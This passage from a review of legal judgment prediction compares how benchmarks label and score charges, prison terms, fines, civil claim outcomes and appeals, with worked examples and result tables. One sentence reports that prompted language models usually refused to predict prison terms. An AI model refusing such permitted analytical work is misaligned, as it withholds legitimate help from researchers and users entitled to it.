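A model predicting the *law article* has to pick out Article 163 of the criminal law, which covers company employees who take bribes. Article 385 describes almost the same conduct by state officials, so the choice between them depends on who employed Gong. The *charge* is the name of the crime and follows almost directly from the article. The article does not fix the *prison term*. It allows up to three years when the sum is "relatively large", and the court chose 24 months. The article also provides for a *fine*, and the court sets the amount.

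Even the permitted range can depend on rules outside the statute. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in Hunan who took 50,000 yuan for timber he did not own. Article 266 allows up to three years for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. Under Hunan's sentencing rules, 50,000 yuan is huge. The man had confessed and repaid the victim, who forgave him. The court imposed three years, the bottom of the higher range. An earlier system that relied mainly on statutes and precedents missed the provincial threshold and suggested one to two years.

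A model can therefore predict the charge correctly from the type of conduct alone. To predict the prison term, it also needs the amounts involved, the local thresholds and the defendant's behaviour after the crime, and it must predict how the judge will use the remaining discretion.

### Charges and articles in CAIL2018

Most work on Chinese charges and prison terms uses *CAIL2018*. Xiao and colleagues began with 5,730,302 criminal documents, which included notices, decision letters and conciliation statements as well as judgements. They kept only the judgements and dropped cases with several defendants, because these make prediction much harder. They also dropped charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times, such as the charge of insulting the national flag. Finally, they excluded the first 102 articles of the criminal law, which they considered unrelated to specific charges. This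 left 2,676,075 cases, or 47 per cent of the original documents, with 183 articles and 202 charges.

These exclusions make the task easier than a court's. A model never has to work out which defendant did what, or recognise a crime with few training examples. The article label also leaves out much of the law on sentencing, because the excluded first 102 articles include the general rules on repeat offenders, voluntary surrender and suspended sentences. The remaining article labels overlap heavily with the charges, and the neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained was 97.6 per cent accurate on both.

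That network was a CNN, which detects short patterns of words. The table compares its results on charges with those of FastText, a fast classifier based on short word sequences, and an SVM that uses weighted word frequencies. Macro-precision and macro-recall are precision and recall averaged over the 202 charges.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 97.6 | 37.0 | 21.4 |
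| FastText | 94.3 | 50.9 | 39.7 |
| SVM | 94.0 | 73.9 | 56.2 |

The CNN can have high accuracy but low macro-recall because accuracy gives each case equal weight, whereas macro-recall is an average over charges, however few cases each one covers. The ten most common charges cover 79 per cent of the cases but make up only 10 / 202, or 5 per cent, of macro-recall. Suppose the next 33 charges cover another 18.6 per cent of the cases, and a model recognises all 43 perfectly but never recognises the other 159. Its accuracy is then 97.6 per cent and its macro-recall 43 / 202, or 21.3 per cent. The CNN's actual errors were surely less regular, but they must have been close to this pattern to produce both figures.

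The SVM made about 35,000 more errors than the CNN on the 965,219 test cases, but its macro-recall was more than twice as high. The CNN would be better for sorting a court's incoming cases, and the SVM for a lawyer who wants a warning that unusual facts may amount to an unusual crime.

Competitors soon did better on rare charges. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a public competition on the dataset that drew 601 teams. It ranked charge predictions by the average of micro-F1, which weights every prediction equally, and macro-F1. The final test used 35,922 documents that the organisers collected after the teams had settled on their models. The leading team reached a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836. Many teams had rebalanced the training data by repeating rare cases or leaving out common ones.

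More recent scores are higher still, but some come from easier selections of cases. On the larger of two *CAIL2018* subsets, Xu and colleagues report a charge accuracy of 97.6 per cent, the same as the CNN's in 2018, and a macro-F1 of 0.91. They removed cases with several charges and charges with fewer than 100 cases, which left 130 of the original 202 charges. Their macro-F1 therefore excludes many of the charges on which the CNN probably failed.

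### Three ways to mark a prison term

A prison term is a number, so a prediction can be nearly right. For the competition, Zhong and colleagues measured the distance between the true term *t* and the predicted term *p*, both in months, as

d = |log(t + 1) − log(p + 1)|.

Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when the term is zero. A prediction gets full marks if d is at most 0.2, loses a fifth of the marks for each further 0.2, and gets none once d exceeds 1. The final score is the average over all cases.

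Zhong and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the default in most programming languages, a prediction of p months for a true term of 12 months earns full marks when p + 1 lies between 10.6 (13 / e^0.2) and 15.9 (13 × e^0.2). Any whole number from 10 to 14 qualifies. For a true term of 120 months, p + 1 must lie between 99.1 and 147.8, so any whole number from 99 to 146 qualifies. The table gives the predictions that earn each mark.

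| Marks | True term 3 months | True term 12 months | True term 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 10–14 | 99–146 |
| 0.8 | 2, 4 | 8–9, 15–18 | 81–98, 147–179 |
| 0.6 | 5–6 | 7, 19–22 | 66–80, 180–219 |
| 0.4 | 1, 7 | 5–6, 23–27 | 54–65, 220–268 |
| 0.2 | 8–9 | 4, 28–34 | 44–53, 269–327 |
| 0 | 0, 10 or more | 3 or less, 35 or more | 43 or less, 328 or more |

The formula allows errors roughly in proportion to the length of the sentence. This seems reasonable, since two extra months matter more to someone facing three months than to someone facing ten years. But it also allows large absolute errors on long sentences. When the true term is ten years, a prediction more than two years too long can still get full marks.

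The best team scored 77.70 out of 100. The score includes partial marks, so it isn't the percentage of terms predicted correctly. A program that always answered "12 months" would earn at least 0.6 for every true term from 7 to 22 months, so it could do quite well if most terms in the test set were in that range.

Most later papers divide prison terms into intervals and count a prediction as correct only if it falls in the right one. Even in the competition, most teams trained their models to predict intervals, because simple linear regression did worse than classification. They also found that the choice of boundaries strongly affected their results. Chen and colleagues give typical intervals as up to 6 months, 6 to 9 months, 9 to 12 months and so on, with all terms over 10 years in the last class.

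A third method uses a ratio. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, a benchmark in which language models write the reasoning and ruling of a Chinese judgement, score a predicted number a against a true number b as

1 − |a − b| / max(a, b).

This is the same as dividing the smaller number by the larger, so a term of half or double the right length scores 0.5. The three methods can rank the same predictions in quite different orders:

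| True term | Predicted term | Competition formula | Typical intervals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 13 months | 1.0 | wrong | 0.85 |
| 2 months | 5 months | 0.4 | right | 0.40 |
| 11 years | 15 years | 0.8 | right | 0.73 |

When a benchmark scores prison terms by interval, a two-month error counts as wrong if it crosses a boundary, but a four-year error counts as correct if both terms fall in the top interval. A court could choose 13 months instead of 11 without seeing the case very differently, so some predictions marked wrong are close to what another judge might have ordered.

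### Why accuracy on prison terms seemed to fall

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues reported an accuracy of 78.2 per cent on prison terms. Recent papers mostly report far lower figures, although their models are stronger. *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports 37.9 per cent for a fine-tuned language model that first lists the likely charges and compares them with the facts. The studies in the table all used cases from *CAIL2018*.

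| Study | Classes | Training cases | CNN | BERT | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | not stated | 1,710,856 | 78.2 | – | 78.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, larger subset | 11 | 1,587,979 | 55.4 | 60.4 | 64.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, smaller subset | 11 | 101,619 | 35.4 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | 11 | 118,399 | – | 31.7 | 37.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | about 65,700 | 39.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |

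The CNN column is the most informative because it shows one kind of model under several label schemes and case selections. Accuracy drops by 23 points between the first two rows, although the amount of training data hardly changes. The most likely cause is that Xu and colleagues divided the prison terms more finely, but they also filtered the cases differently, and the CNNs were not identical. The 78.2 per cent from 2018 is therefore of historical interest only, since nobody can tell how hard the task was without knowing the boundaries between the classes.

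Both of Xu and colleagues' subsets have 11 classes, so different class boundaries cannot explain the 20-point gap between them. They attribute the higher scores to the larger training set, but the mix of cases probably contributes too. From the smaller subset to the larger, the CNN's accuracy on charges rises by 13 points, but its macro-F1 rises by less than 2. If the extra training data had made the model much better at recognising each crime, macro-F1 should have risen more. On prison terms, accuracy rises by 20 points and macro-F1 by 10, so more data may have helped there, along with a larger share of common and easy cases.

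Judges' discretion may limit all of these scores. Deng and colleagues found that as they repeated the training data, scores on charges improved and then levelled off, while most measures for prison terms fell markedly after the third pass. They suggest that judges may choose terms in different intervals for similar cases, so a model trained too long on the same cases starts to memorise individual prison terms. They also suspect that this discretion explains why the models scored similarly on prison terms, because a measure based on rigid intervals cannot fully allow for it.

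### Recent systems for sentencing

The 46.2 per cent in the last row of the table comes from a system designed to find rules such as the Hunan threshold. Chen and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and let it search statutes, legal books, about 10.7 million earlier judgements, and 200 provincial and municipal sentencing guidelines while it reasoned. The model lists the factors that affect the sentence, searches for missing information and gives an exact term, which the researchers convert to an interval for scoring. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with four fifths of the reward based on reaching the right interval and one fifth on how well another language model rated the list of factors.

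The system's lead over much older methods is small on *CAIL2018*. An SVM based on word frequencies had an accuracy of 42.1 per cent, four points lower than the system's, and a macro-F1 of 26.7 against the system's 28.8. The lead grows to 11 points (44.3 against 33.2 per cent) on CJO22, a separate set of 1,698 cases with much longer descriptions. Chen and colleagues trained none of the models on CJO22, so the result there is better evidence that the system has learned something about sentencing in general. The SVM may depend more on wordings particular to *CAIL2018*.

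The additional legal sources also seem to help. After 120 training steps, accuracy on CJO22 was 38.4 per cent for the full system and 34.2 per cent when Chen and colleagues limited the search to statutes. The reward treats a near miss across a boundary as a complete failure, so the label scheme affects what the model learns as well as how it scores.

General-purpose models vary widely in accuracy on this task. Without additional training or retrieval, Qwen3-8B predicted the right interval in 11.4 per cent of the *CAIL2018* cases when it answered directly and in 20.6 per cent when it reasoned first. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters reached 38.1 per cent without reasoning first. In 2024, Deng and colleagues left prison terms out of their experiments with prompted models because the models usually refused to give one.

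Some evaluations combine the outputs into a single figure, which hides these differences. Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, tested models such as OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on 300 *CAIL2018* cases. Their score gives charges and articles a weight of 0.3 each and the sentence a weight of 0.4. A model that got every charge and article right would score 60 per cent with no correct sentences and 80 per cent with half of them correct. Another model could also reach 80 per cent with more accurate sentences and less accurate charges. The published formula also weights each case by the logarithm of the number of defendants. Every *CAIL2018* case has only one defendant, which makes this weight zero, so Yu and colleagues must have averaged these cases in some other way.

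### Fines and imprisonment in Korean trial courts

LJP-Criminal, a task in the Korean benchmark of Hwang and colleagues, includes the type of punishment in the prediction. It contains 10,500 first-instance cases, 1,500 for each of seven offences: indecent assault, obstructing officials, injury in traffic accidents, drunk driving, fraud, inflicting bodily injury and violence. Each case has one defendant and one charge. A model predicts a fine, imprisonment with labour and imprisonment without labour as three separate outputs from the court-written facts. A language model extracted the fine amounts and prison terms from the rulings.

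Hwang and colleagues defined the labels at four levels. At level 0, a model predicts only whether the court imposed each punishment. At level 1, it predicts none, low or high, with the boundary between low and high set so that the two are about equally common. Level 2 has five classes for fines and six for imprisonment, and level 3 requires the exact number.

The boundary between low and high at level 1 is 2 million won for fines and 6 months for prison. For level 2, Hwang and colleagues considered both the distribution of the data and Korean law. Two of the boundaries for fines are the amounts from which a public official can lose their post, 1 million won for sexual offences and 3 million won for other crimes. This gives them a legal meaning, at least for officials, which a boundary chosen only to balance the classes would lack. Balancing does give a model enough examples on both sides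 of a boundary, but it was not always possible. The highest class for imprisonment at level 2, five years or more, contains one case.

The table shows the F1 for different inputs to LCube-base, a small language model that Hwang and colleagues had trained on Korean judgements. It also shows a baseline that always predicts the most frequent punishment other than "none", which is excluded because a correct "none" earns no credit under their version of F1.

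| Output | Most frequent label | Name of the offence | Facts | Facts and sentencing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, level 0 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 67.2 | 77.5 |
| Fine, level 1 | 34.3 | 55.3 | 60.1 | 69.1 |
| Fine, level 2 | 30.1 | 42.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |
| Prison with labour, level 0 | 67.9 | 75.0 | 82.2 | 87.2 |
| Prison with labour, level 1 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Prison with labour, level 2 | 42.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 74.6 |
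| Prison without labour, level 0 | 15.5 | 74.6 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| Prison without labour, level 1 | 8.8 | 49.4 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| Prison without labour, level 2 | 11.9 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 72.7 |

The baseline is high at level 0 because the courts imposed a fine in 39.5 per cent of the test cases, so always answering "fine" has a precision of 0.395 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.566. For prison with labour, the model's F1 falls from 82.2 at level 0 to 69.3 at level 2, but the baseline falls further, so the gain over baseline stays between 0.45 and 0.47 as the labels get finer.

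F1 can rise even when the number of classes increases. For prison without labour, it rises from 55.2 at level 1, which has three classes, to 70.3 at level 2, which has six. The level 1 boundary is just above 6 months and splits these prison terms almost in half. At level 2, about three quarters of them fall into one class, from 6 months to just under 12. A model that cannot distinguish a 6-month case from an 8-month case is therefore often wrong at level 1, but this does not lower its score at level 2, where both cases belong to the same class.

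At level 3, where a prediction must match the exact number to be correct, the same model's F1 was 20.0 for fines, 49.9 for prison with labour and 39.1 for prison without labour. Exact prison terms are easier to predict than they sound, since 31 per cent of prison sentences with labour have the same length.

In one control experiment, Hwang and colleagues replaced the facts with the name of the offence. The F1 of LCube-base fell by 3.7 to 8.9 points, which they take as clear evidence that the facts matter. But at level 2, the name alone achieved 73 per cent of the model's improvement over the baseline for fines and 80 per cent for prison with labour. This suggests that at this level the model had mostly learned the usual punishment for each of seven offences. For fines at level 2, the 4.4-point loss is also not much larger than the variation between training runs, which Hwang and colleagues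 put at 2.8 points.

Relying on the offence to predict a sentence is legally sound, but it doesn't require reading the individual case. Prison without labour is the extreme example, because in this dataset it occurs only in traffic-injury cases. A rule that predicted this sentence for every traffic-injury case and no others would have an F1 of about 0.74 at level 0, as high as the model achieves with the name of the offence.

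In another control, LCube-base received the judge's reasons for the sentence along with the facts. These reasons include the permitted range of punishment, the defendant's age and attitude, and the victim's opinion. F1 rose by 14 points for fines at level 2 and by about 5 points at every level for prison with labour. The facts alone evidently lack much of what determines a sentence. But part of the increase may occur because a model can rule out a fine if the reasons give a range in months of imprisonment.

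Including the judge's reasons slightly lowered LCube-base's scores for prison without labour at levels 0 and 1, but it improved a larger version of the model on all nine outputs. Although the reasons helped predict fines, neither version scored above an F1 of 61 with them for fines at level 2.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the victim's gender, which should not matter, affected the model's predictions. They swapped it in 131 test cases of indecent assault. The prediction changed in 11 cases, and in 10 of those the predicted sentence became lighter when a female victim was changed to male. The dataset has 1,451 female victims of this offence and only 74 male ones, so the model had few examples of male victims to learn from.

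### Calculating a fine and scoring one

Some fines follow from published rules, so a program can calculate the permitted range instead of learning it from past cases. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) proposes this approach for minor traffic offences. A language model extracts the relevant facts from police records and links each one to its source, and a prosecutor confirms them. A solver, a program that applies logical and arithmetic rules exactly, then calculates the fine from the 2026 sentencing guidelines.

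For driving without a licence, the guidelines recommend a fine of 1 to 2 million won in the basic range, 500,000 to 1.5 million if mitigating factors prevail, and 1.5 to 3 million if aggravating factors prevail. Two special mitigating factors, with no aggravating factors to offset them, also halve the minimum, making the range 250,000 to 1.5 million won. The guidelines recommend prison instead of a fine for a driver in the basic range who has three similar convictions in the past five years.

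Lee has not yet tested the design on cases, and its accuracy would depend on how well the language model extracts the facts. The calculation produces a range of fines, but the draft indictment must state one figure, and Lee gives no rule for choosing it, so the choice is left to discretion. A benchmark that requires the exact fine therefore tests this discretionary choice as well as the rules. If it instead accepted any fine within the legal range, it would test only the rules and would count some fines as correct that the court did not impose.

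Hu and colleagues tested nine models on *ChJGBench*, which contains 1,022 criminal cases from 2019 to 2024. They scored fines by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual amounts by the larger. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest at 0.611, followed by Qwen3-Max at 0.594, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.574. Gemini also scored 0.786 on the main punishment, which is usually a prison term, and had an F1 of 0.974 on charges. Charges were therefore easiest to predict and fines hardest, as in the earlier datasets, although these models worked from a few examples in the prompt instead of thousands of training cases.

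A ratio of 0.611 is about what a model would score if it predicted 6,100 yuan every time the court ordered 10,000, so the predictions were typically off by a considerable amount. The average covers only defendants whom the court fined, so it does not penalize a model for predicting a fine where the court imposed none. Hwang and colleagues count that mistake as a false positive.

### Sentences that do not fit the label

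A prison-term label can omit whether the sentence was *suspended*. In an example from the Korean dataset, a court sentenced a defendant to three months in prison for fraud but suspended the sentence for one year. The label is three months of imprisonment with labour, the same as for someone who has to serve the time. A model can therefore match the label without predicting whether the defendant goes to prison. The outputs of *CAIL2018* don't include suspension either, so neither benchmark tests what may be the most important part of the ruling for the defendant.

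Scores for cases with *several charges* depend on whether partly correct predictions earn credit. Suppose a court convicts someone of robbery and theft, and a model predicts only robbery. Deng and colleagues, who kept such cases, count this prediction as wrong because they require the complete set of charges. Yu and colleagues calculate F1 for each defendant, so the prediction earns 0.67, from a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The stricter rule is one reason why the best charge accuracy of Deng and colleagues is 77.9 per cent, while Xu and colleagues, who removed these cases, report 97.6 per cent. The prison term is also harder to interpret when there are several charges, because a single number for the whole sentence does not show how much each crime contributed.

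The Chinese articles on fraud and bribery quoted above normally combine a fine with a prison term, but the three outputs of CAIL2018 omit the fine. A prediction can match all three and still miss what the defendant has to pay. LJP-Criminal could represent the combination because it has separate outputs for fines and prison. However, the shares of its test cases with a fine, prison with labour and prison without labour add up to 99.3 per cent, which suggests that nearly every defendant received exactly one of the three. ChJGBench scores the fine and the main punishment separately.

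Life sentences have no length in months, but the competition formula requires a whole number and doesn't specify one for life. Chen and colleagues removed life sentences, death sentences and prison terms of zero, so their accuracy figures don't cover the most serious crimes or defendants who avoided prison. Hu and colleagues kept life and death sentences in *ChJGBench* but require an exact match, so if the court imposed life, predictions of 25 years and one month both score 0.

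## Civil and human rights outcomes as labels: claims granted, appeals allowed, violations found

In a criminal case, the sentence alone can serve as the label. Civil claims, appeals and human rights applications are requests, so their labels have to relate the court's decision to what someone asked for. Such labels matter because civil disputes are a large share of the courts' caseload. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that civil and administrative cases make up as much as 84.1 per cent of court cases in the United States and 69.4 per cent in Korea.

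### The share of a claim that a court awards

The label in LJP-Civil, the civil task in the Korean benchmark of Hwang and colleagues, is the *claim acceptance degree*, which is the money awarded divided by the money claimed. In one of their examples, a car insurer had paid out 333,931,050 won after a road accident and sued the body in charge of the road for 66,786,210 won. The court awarded 33,393,105 won, so the claim acceptance degree is 0.5. The insurer claimed exactly a fifth of what it had paid and received exactly a tenth, so the 0.5 probably reflects a disagreement about the defendant's share of the blame.

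The dataset covers first-instance cases about damages (2,000 cases), unjust enrichment (1,004), indemnification (929) and loans (745). A model receives the court-written facts and the *gist of claim*, which sets out what the plaintiff wants the court to order. It does not receive either side's arguments, because Hwang and colleagues could not reliably separate them from the court's reasoning. They also excluded cases with counterclaims, because a single ratio could not describe the result when the defendant also demands something. A language model extracted both sums from each judgement.

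Hwang and colleagues turn the ratio into classes in two ways. The simpler scheme has three classes: rejected (2,862 cases), partly accepted (2,132) and fully accepted (87). These counts include an additional test set of 403 cases. The finer scheme has 13 bands, nearly all of them 0.1 wide. The lowest band runs from 0 to just under 0.05 and contains 2,935 cases. The next ten each contain 143 to 294 cases, and the top two, for ratios of 1.05 or more, contain eight in total.

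The lowest band has 73 more cases than the "rejected" class because it includes cases in which the court awarded something, but less than 5 per cent of the claim. The three-class scheme counts these cases as partial successes, while the 13-band scheme gives them the same label as complete defeats. Either choice is defensible, because a plaintiff who wins 2 per cent of a claim may have proved that the defendant was liable, but few clients would call the result a success.

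The schemes also differ at the upper end. "Fully accepted" requires a ratio of exactly 1, while the band around 1 also includes awards of 95 per cent or slightly more than 100. A ratio can exceed 1 when interest is included. None of the three class definitions covers such a ratio, although the class totals include every case. In the insurance case, the court added interest at 5 per cent a year from March 2020 to January 2022 and at 12 per cent after that, but the label of 0.5 excludes it. Counting the interest up to January 2022 in the award but not the claim would raise the ratio to 0.546, just below the boundary with the next band.

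### Similar scores with different gains

The table shows the accuracy of always giving the same answer and of LCube-base, the small Korean language model that Hwang and colleagues also used for criminal cases.

| Prediction | Three classes | 13 bands |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| LCube-base, claim only | 58.5 | – |
| LCube-base, facts and claim | 67.6 | 58.8 |
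| Gain over baseline, facts and claim | 0.25 | 0.035 |

On three classes, the gain over baseline is (67.6 − 56.6) / (100 − 56.6), or about 25 per cent of the possible improvement. On 13 bands, it is (58.8 − 57.3) / (100 − 57.3), or about 3.5 per cent. The first gain is about seven times the second, although the scores are less than nine points apart. The percentages fit the additional test set of 403 cases, where the model got about 44 more cases right than the constant answer on three classes and about 6 more on 13 bands.

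A model can score low on the bands even if it has learned something about who wins. A program that recognised every case in the lowest band and answered 0.5, the most common of the other bands, for all the rest would be right in 64 per cent of the dataset's cases. If it divided the cases the same way but answered "rejected" and "partly accepted", it would be right in 97 per cent of them under the three-class scheme. Most of the difficulty of the 13-band task therefore lies in predicting the amount. Accuracy also gives no more credit for predicting 0.6 than for predicting 1 when the true value is 0.5.

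A model that tries to predict amounts can even score below the baseline. Hwang and colleagues further trained several models on Korean judgements, which had improved their results on other tasks. But on the 13 bands, four of these models scored below the constant answer, the lowest at 52.6 per cent.

Given only the claim and no facts, LCube-base kept 17 per cent of its improvement over the three-class baseline. In the criminal task, the name of the offence alone gave 73 per cent of the improvement for fines and 80 per cent for prison with labour, at the level with the most classes. A claim seems to predict the winner much less well than an offence predicts the usual punishment. The rest of the improvement came with the court-written facts, so some of it may depend on how judges describe events when they are about to reject a claim.

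The score also barely measures how well a model predicts that a claim will be accepted in full. The court did this in only 2 per cent of the test cases, so a model that never predicted this outcome would lose at most two points.

### How the plaintiff affects the label

The plaintiff chooses the denominator of the claim acceptance degree, which is the amount claimed. If the insurer had claimed twice as much and the court had made the same award for the same reasons, the ratio would have been 0.25. If it had claimed only 33,393,105 won, the ratio would have been 1 and the label "fully accepted". An inflated claim lowers the label even when the law, the facts and the award stay the same.

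Plaintiffs have some reason not to inflate their claims. In the insurance case, the court made the insurer bear half the litigation costs. But how far a claim exceeds a realistic award probably also depends on the kind of case. A lender can usually read the sum owed from the contract, whereas an injured person has to estimate what the injury is worth. Both cases would get the same label if the ratio were 0.5, although that would be a bad result for the lender and might be an ordinary one for the injured person.

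One alternative is to predict the award itself. The European Court of Human Rights can award money for suffering, humiliation and similar harm, and no formula fixes the amount. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, collected 14,575 judgements in which the court had found at least one violation. Their models take the court's account of the facts, the articles violated and details such as the country and the year, and output an amount in euros.

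Pu and colleagues withhold the sum that the applicant claimed, so an inflated claim can affect the label only if it affects the award. This makes the task harder than a lawyer's, because a lawyer would know the claim before the court decides. The list of violated articles makes the task easier, because it comes from the judgement.

On the most recent 2,897 cases, always predicting the median award from the training data gave an average error of €11,006. The best model, a set of decision trees using features extracted from the case, had an average error of €9,881, or 10.2 per cent lower. Half of its predictions were within €2,315 of the true amount, so a few very large awards dominate these averages. Trained models did better than prompted language models, the best of which had an error only about 2 per cent lower than always predicting the median.

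Awards of zero were particularly hard to recognise. Always predicting zero gives an F1 of 0.495 for these awards, which implies that they made up about a third of the test set. The decision trees scored 0.190, and the best method, which takes the median award from similar earlier cases, scored 0.530. The court found a violation in every case, so an award of zero does not mean that the applicant lost.

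Hu and colleagues also score amounts in *ChJGBench*, which contains 1,650 civil and 790 administrative cases besides its criminal cases. For each debtor, they take the total payment that the model predicts and the total that the court ordered, and divide the smaller by the larger, as they do for fines. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest in civil cases at 0.758, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.747. Both scored higher than they did on criminal fines.

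A model might get a partial payment score by copying the claim. If the court awards no more than the plaintiff asked for, the score for predicting the full claimed sum is the award divided by the claim, which is the claim acceptance degree. In the Korean data, this strategy would score about 0.5 on average in cases with an award. It would probably score higher in Chinese civil cases, where courts seem to grant claims in full more often. The payment score also covers only cases in which the court ordered a payment, so predicting a payment where the court ordered none does not lower it. In administrative cases, where the payment may be a refund or compensation from a public authority, the best score was only 0.441.

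### One label per case or one per claim

Many plaintiffs make several claims. Suppose a plaintiff asks for €10,000 for repairs and €10,000 for lost income. In ruling A, the court grants the first claim in full and rejects the second. In ruling B, it grants half of each.

| Label scheme | Ruling A | Ruling B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim acceptance degree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three classes for the whole case | partial | partial |
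| Total payment | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Three classes for each claim | full, rejected | partial, partial |

Only the last scheme distinguishes the two rulings, although they may rest on quite different reasoning. The court may have found in ruling A that the plaintiff proved one loss but not the other, and in ruling B that the plaintiff was half to blame for the accident.

The choice of unit also changes the baseline. Liu and colleagues, whose 657 Chinese cases served to compare evidence lists with court-found facts, count the same rulings both ways:

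| Unit | Full success | Partial success | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,630 claims | 631 (38.7%) | 621 (38.1%) | 378 (23.2%) |
| 657 cases | 166 (25.3%) | 397 (60.4%) | 94 (14.3%) |

Partial success is much more common for whole cases than for individual claims because any mixture of results counts as partial. On the whole-case labels, an accuracy of 60 per cent would be no better than always predicting the same outcome, but on the claim labels it would be a gain of about 0.35.

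Even for a single claim, "partially supported" covers a wide range of awards. Under the annotation rule of Liu and colleagues, a claim is not "fully supported" if the sum awarded differs even slightly from the sum claimed, and it is not "rejected" if the court recognises even a small part of the damages. Awards of 99 per cent and 1 per cent of the sum claimed can therefore have the same label. The landlord in the restaurant dispute won about 25 per cent of the sum claimed, and that claim is also labelled "partially supported".

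The landlord's second claim was that the tenant should pay all the costs of the litigation. The court made the tenant pay 347 of 1,571 yuan, or 22 per cent, so this claim is also "partially supported". It counts as much towards a model's accuracy as the claim for rent, although the division of costs seems to follow from the result on the rent. In cases with such a claim, a model's success or failure on the main result may be counted twice. The 1,630 claims therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would.

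Claim-level results can also show that a model is biased towards one side. The next table groups accuracy on claims by the outcome of the whole case. In this setup, the models predicted the facts from the evidence before predicting the result.

| Model | All cases | Plaintiff won everything | Plaintiff won in part | Plaintiff lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 67.0 | 44.5 | 60.5 |
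| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.6 | 84.8 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.1 | 76.0 | 45.2 | 16.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about one point apart overall, but GPT-4o would be more useful to a defendant's lawyer. Qwen2.5-14B rarely identified complete defeats. Liu and colleagues suggest that complete wins are easier to predict because plaintiffs who win everything usually have strong evidence. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the large differences between models on defeats.

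A benchmark can avoid a high baseline by balancing the classes. In *LexPilot*, the consultation benchmark, courts supported 35.5 per cent of the claims, partly supported 33.3 per cent and dismissed 31.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues keep one label per case but use macro-F1, which gives a low score to a model that always gives the same answer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.828 when predicting whether the court upheld, partly upheld or rejected the plaintiff's claims as a whole. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested with court-found facts reached only 56.4 per cent accuracy, but the studies used different cases and measures, and Hu and colleagues tested newer models. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from predicting one outcome per case instead of one per claim.

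Some claims end without a winner. For the UK Employment Tribunal, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) adds the label "other" to "win" and "lose" to cover outcomes such as the tribunal letting a claim proceed or transferring the case. Lera and colleagues use settlement as their third outcome in American litigation. Neither of these third labels means partial success, so three-class scores from such studies are not comparable with the Korean or Chinese ones.

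### From accepted claims to a verdict

A task on Japanese tort cases at COLIEE, a competition for legal information processing, asks systems to predict both which claims the court accepted and whether it found a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or defamation. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) reports that each case contains the undisputed facts, both parties' claims and the court's decision. A "claim" here is a point that either party wants the court to accept, and need not be a demand for money.

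This design is attractive because it uses undisputed facts. The deciding court has less room to shape facts the parties agree on, and the disputed points appear as claims whose outcomes the model has to predict.

The relation between the claims and the verdict is hard to model. One rule in the 2025 system reverses the predicted verdict if the predicted loser has both more accepted claims and fewer rejected ones than the predicted winner. Counting claims this way can contradict the law. To win on negligent misrepresentation, Jake Moffatt had to prove all five of its elements. If the tribunal had accepted four of them but rejected reliance, Moffatt would have lost.

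*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) describes a system that uses the conflicts between claims instead. The system first estimates how likely the court is to accept each claim, then checks every pair of plaintiff's and defendant's claims for a contradiction. When two claims conflict, one can defeat the other only if its estimated probability of acceptance is at least as high. This is closer to how a dispute works, since a court can't accept both that a driver stopped at a red light and that the driver went through it. The method still depends on the first estimates being good.

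Those estimates remain moderate. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes another entry in the same competition, a combination of five models. The three supervised models among them had F1 scores of 0.689 to 0.693 on claims. The paper takes this narrow range as a sign that training a model on claims and verdicts together improves verdict prediction more than claim prediction.

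### Appeals allowed and dismissed

Appeal benchmarks usually reduce the outcome to two labels, such as "approval" and "dismissal" in the Swiss dataset, so their designers must decide how to label partial success. In *Vichara* (2026), a system for Indian appeals, an appeal counts as granted if the appellant receives all or part of the relief sought, and as dismissed only if the court denies all of it. If someone asks for an acquittal or at least a shorter sentence, and gets the shorter sentence, the appeal has the same label as one that ends in acquittal. In the Korean three-class scheme, a result like this would be in the middle class.

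The label's meaning also depends on who appealed. If a trial court orders a company to pay damages and the company appeals, "dismissed" means the plaintiff keeps the money. If the court rejects the claim and the plaintiff appeals, "dismissed" means the plaintiff gets nothing. A model therefore has to identify the appellant and the relief sought before the facts can help it much.

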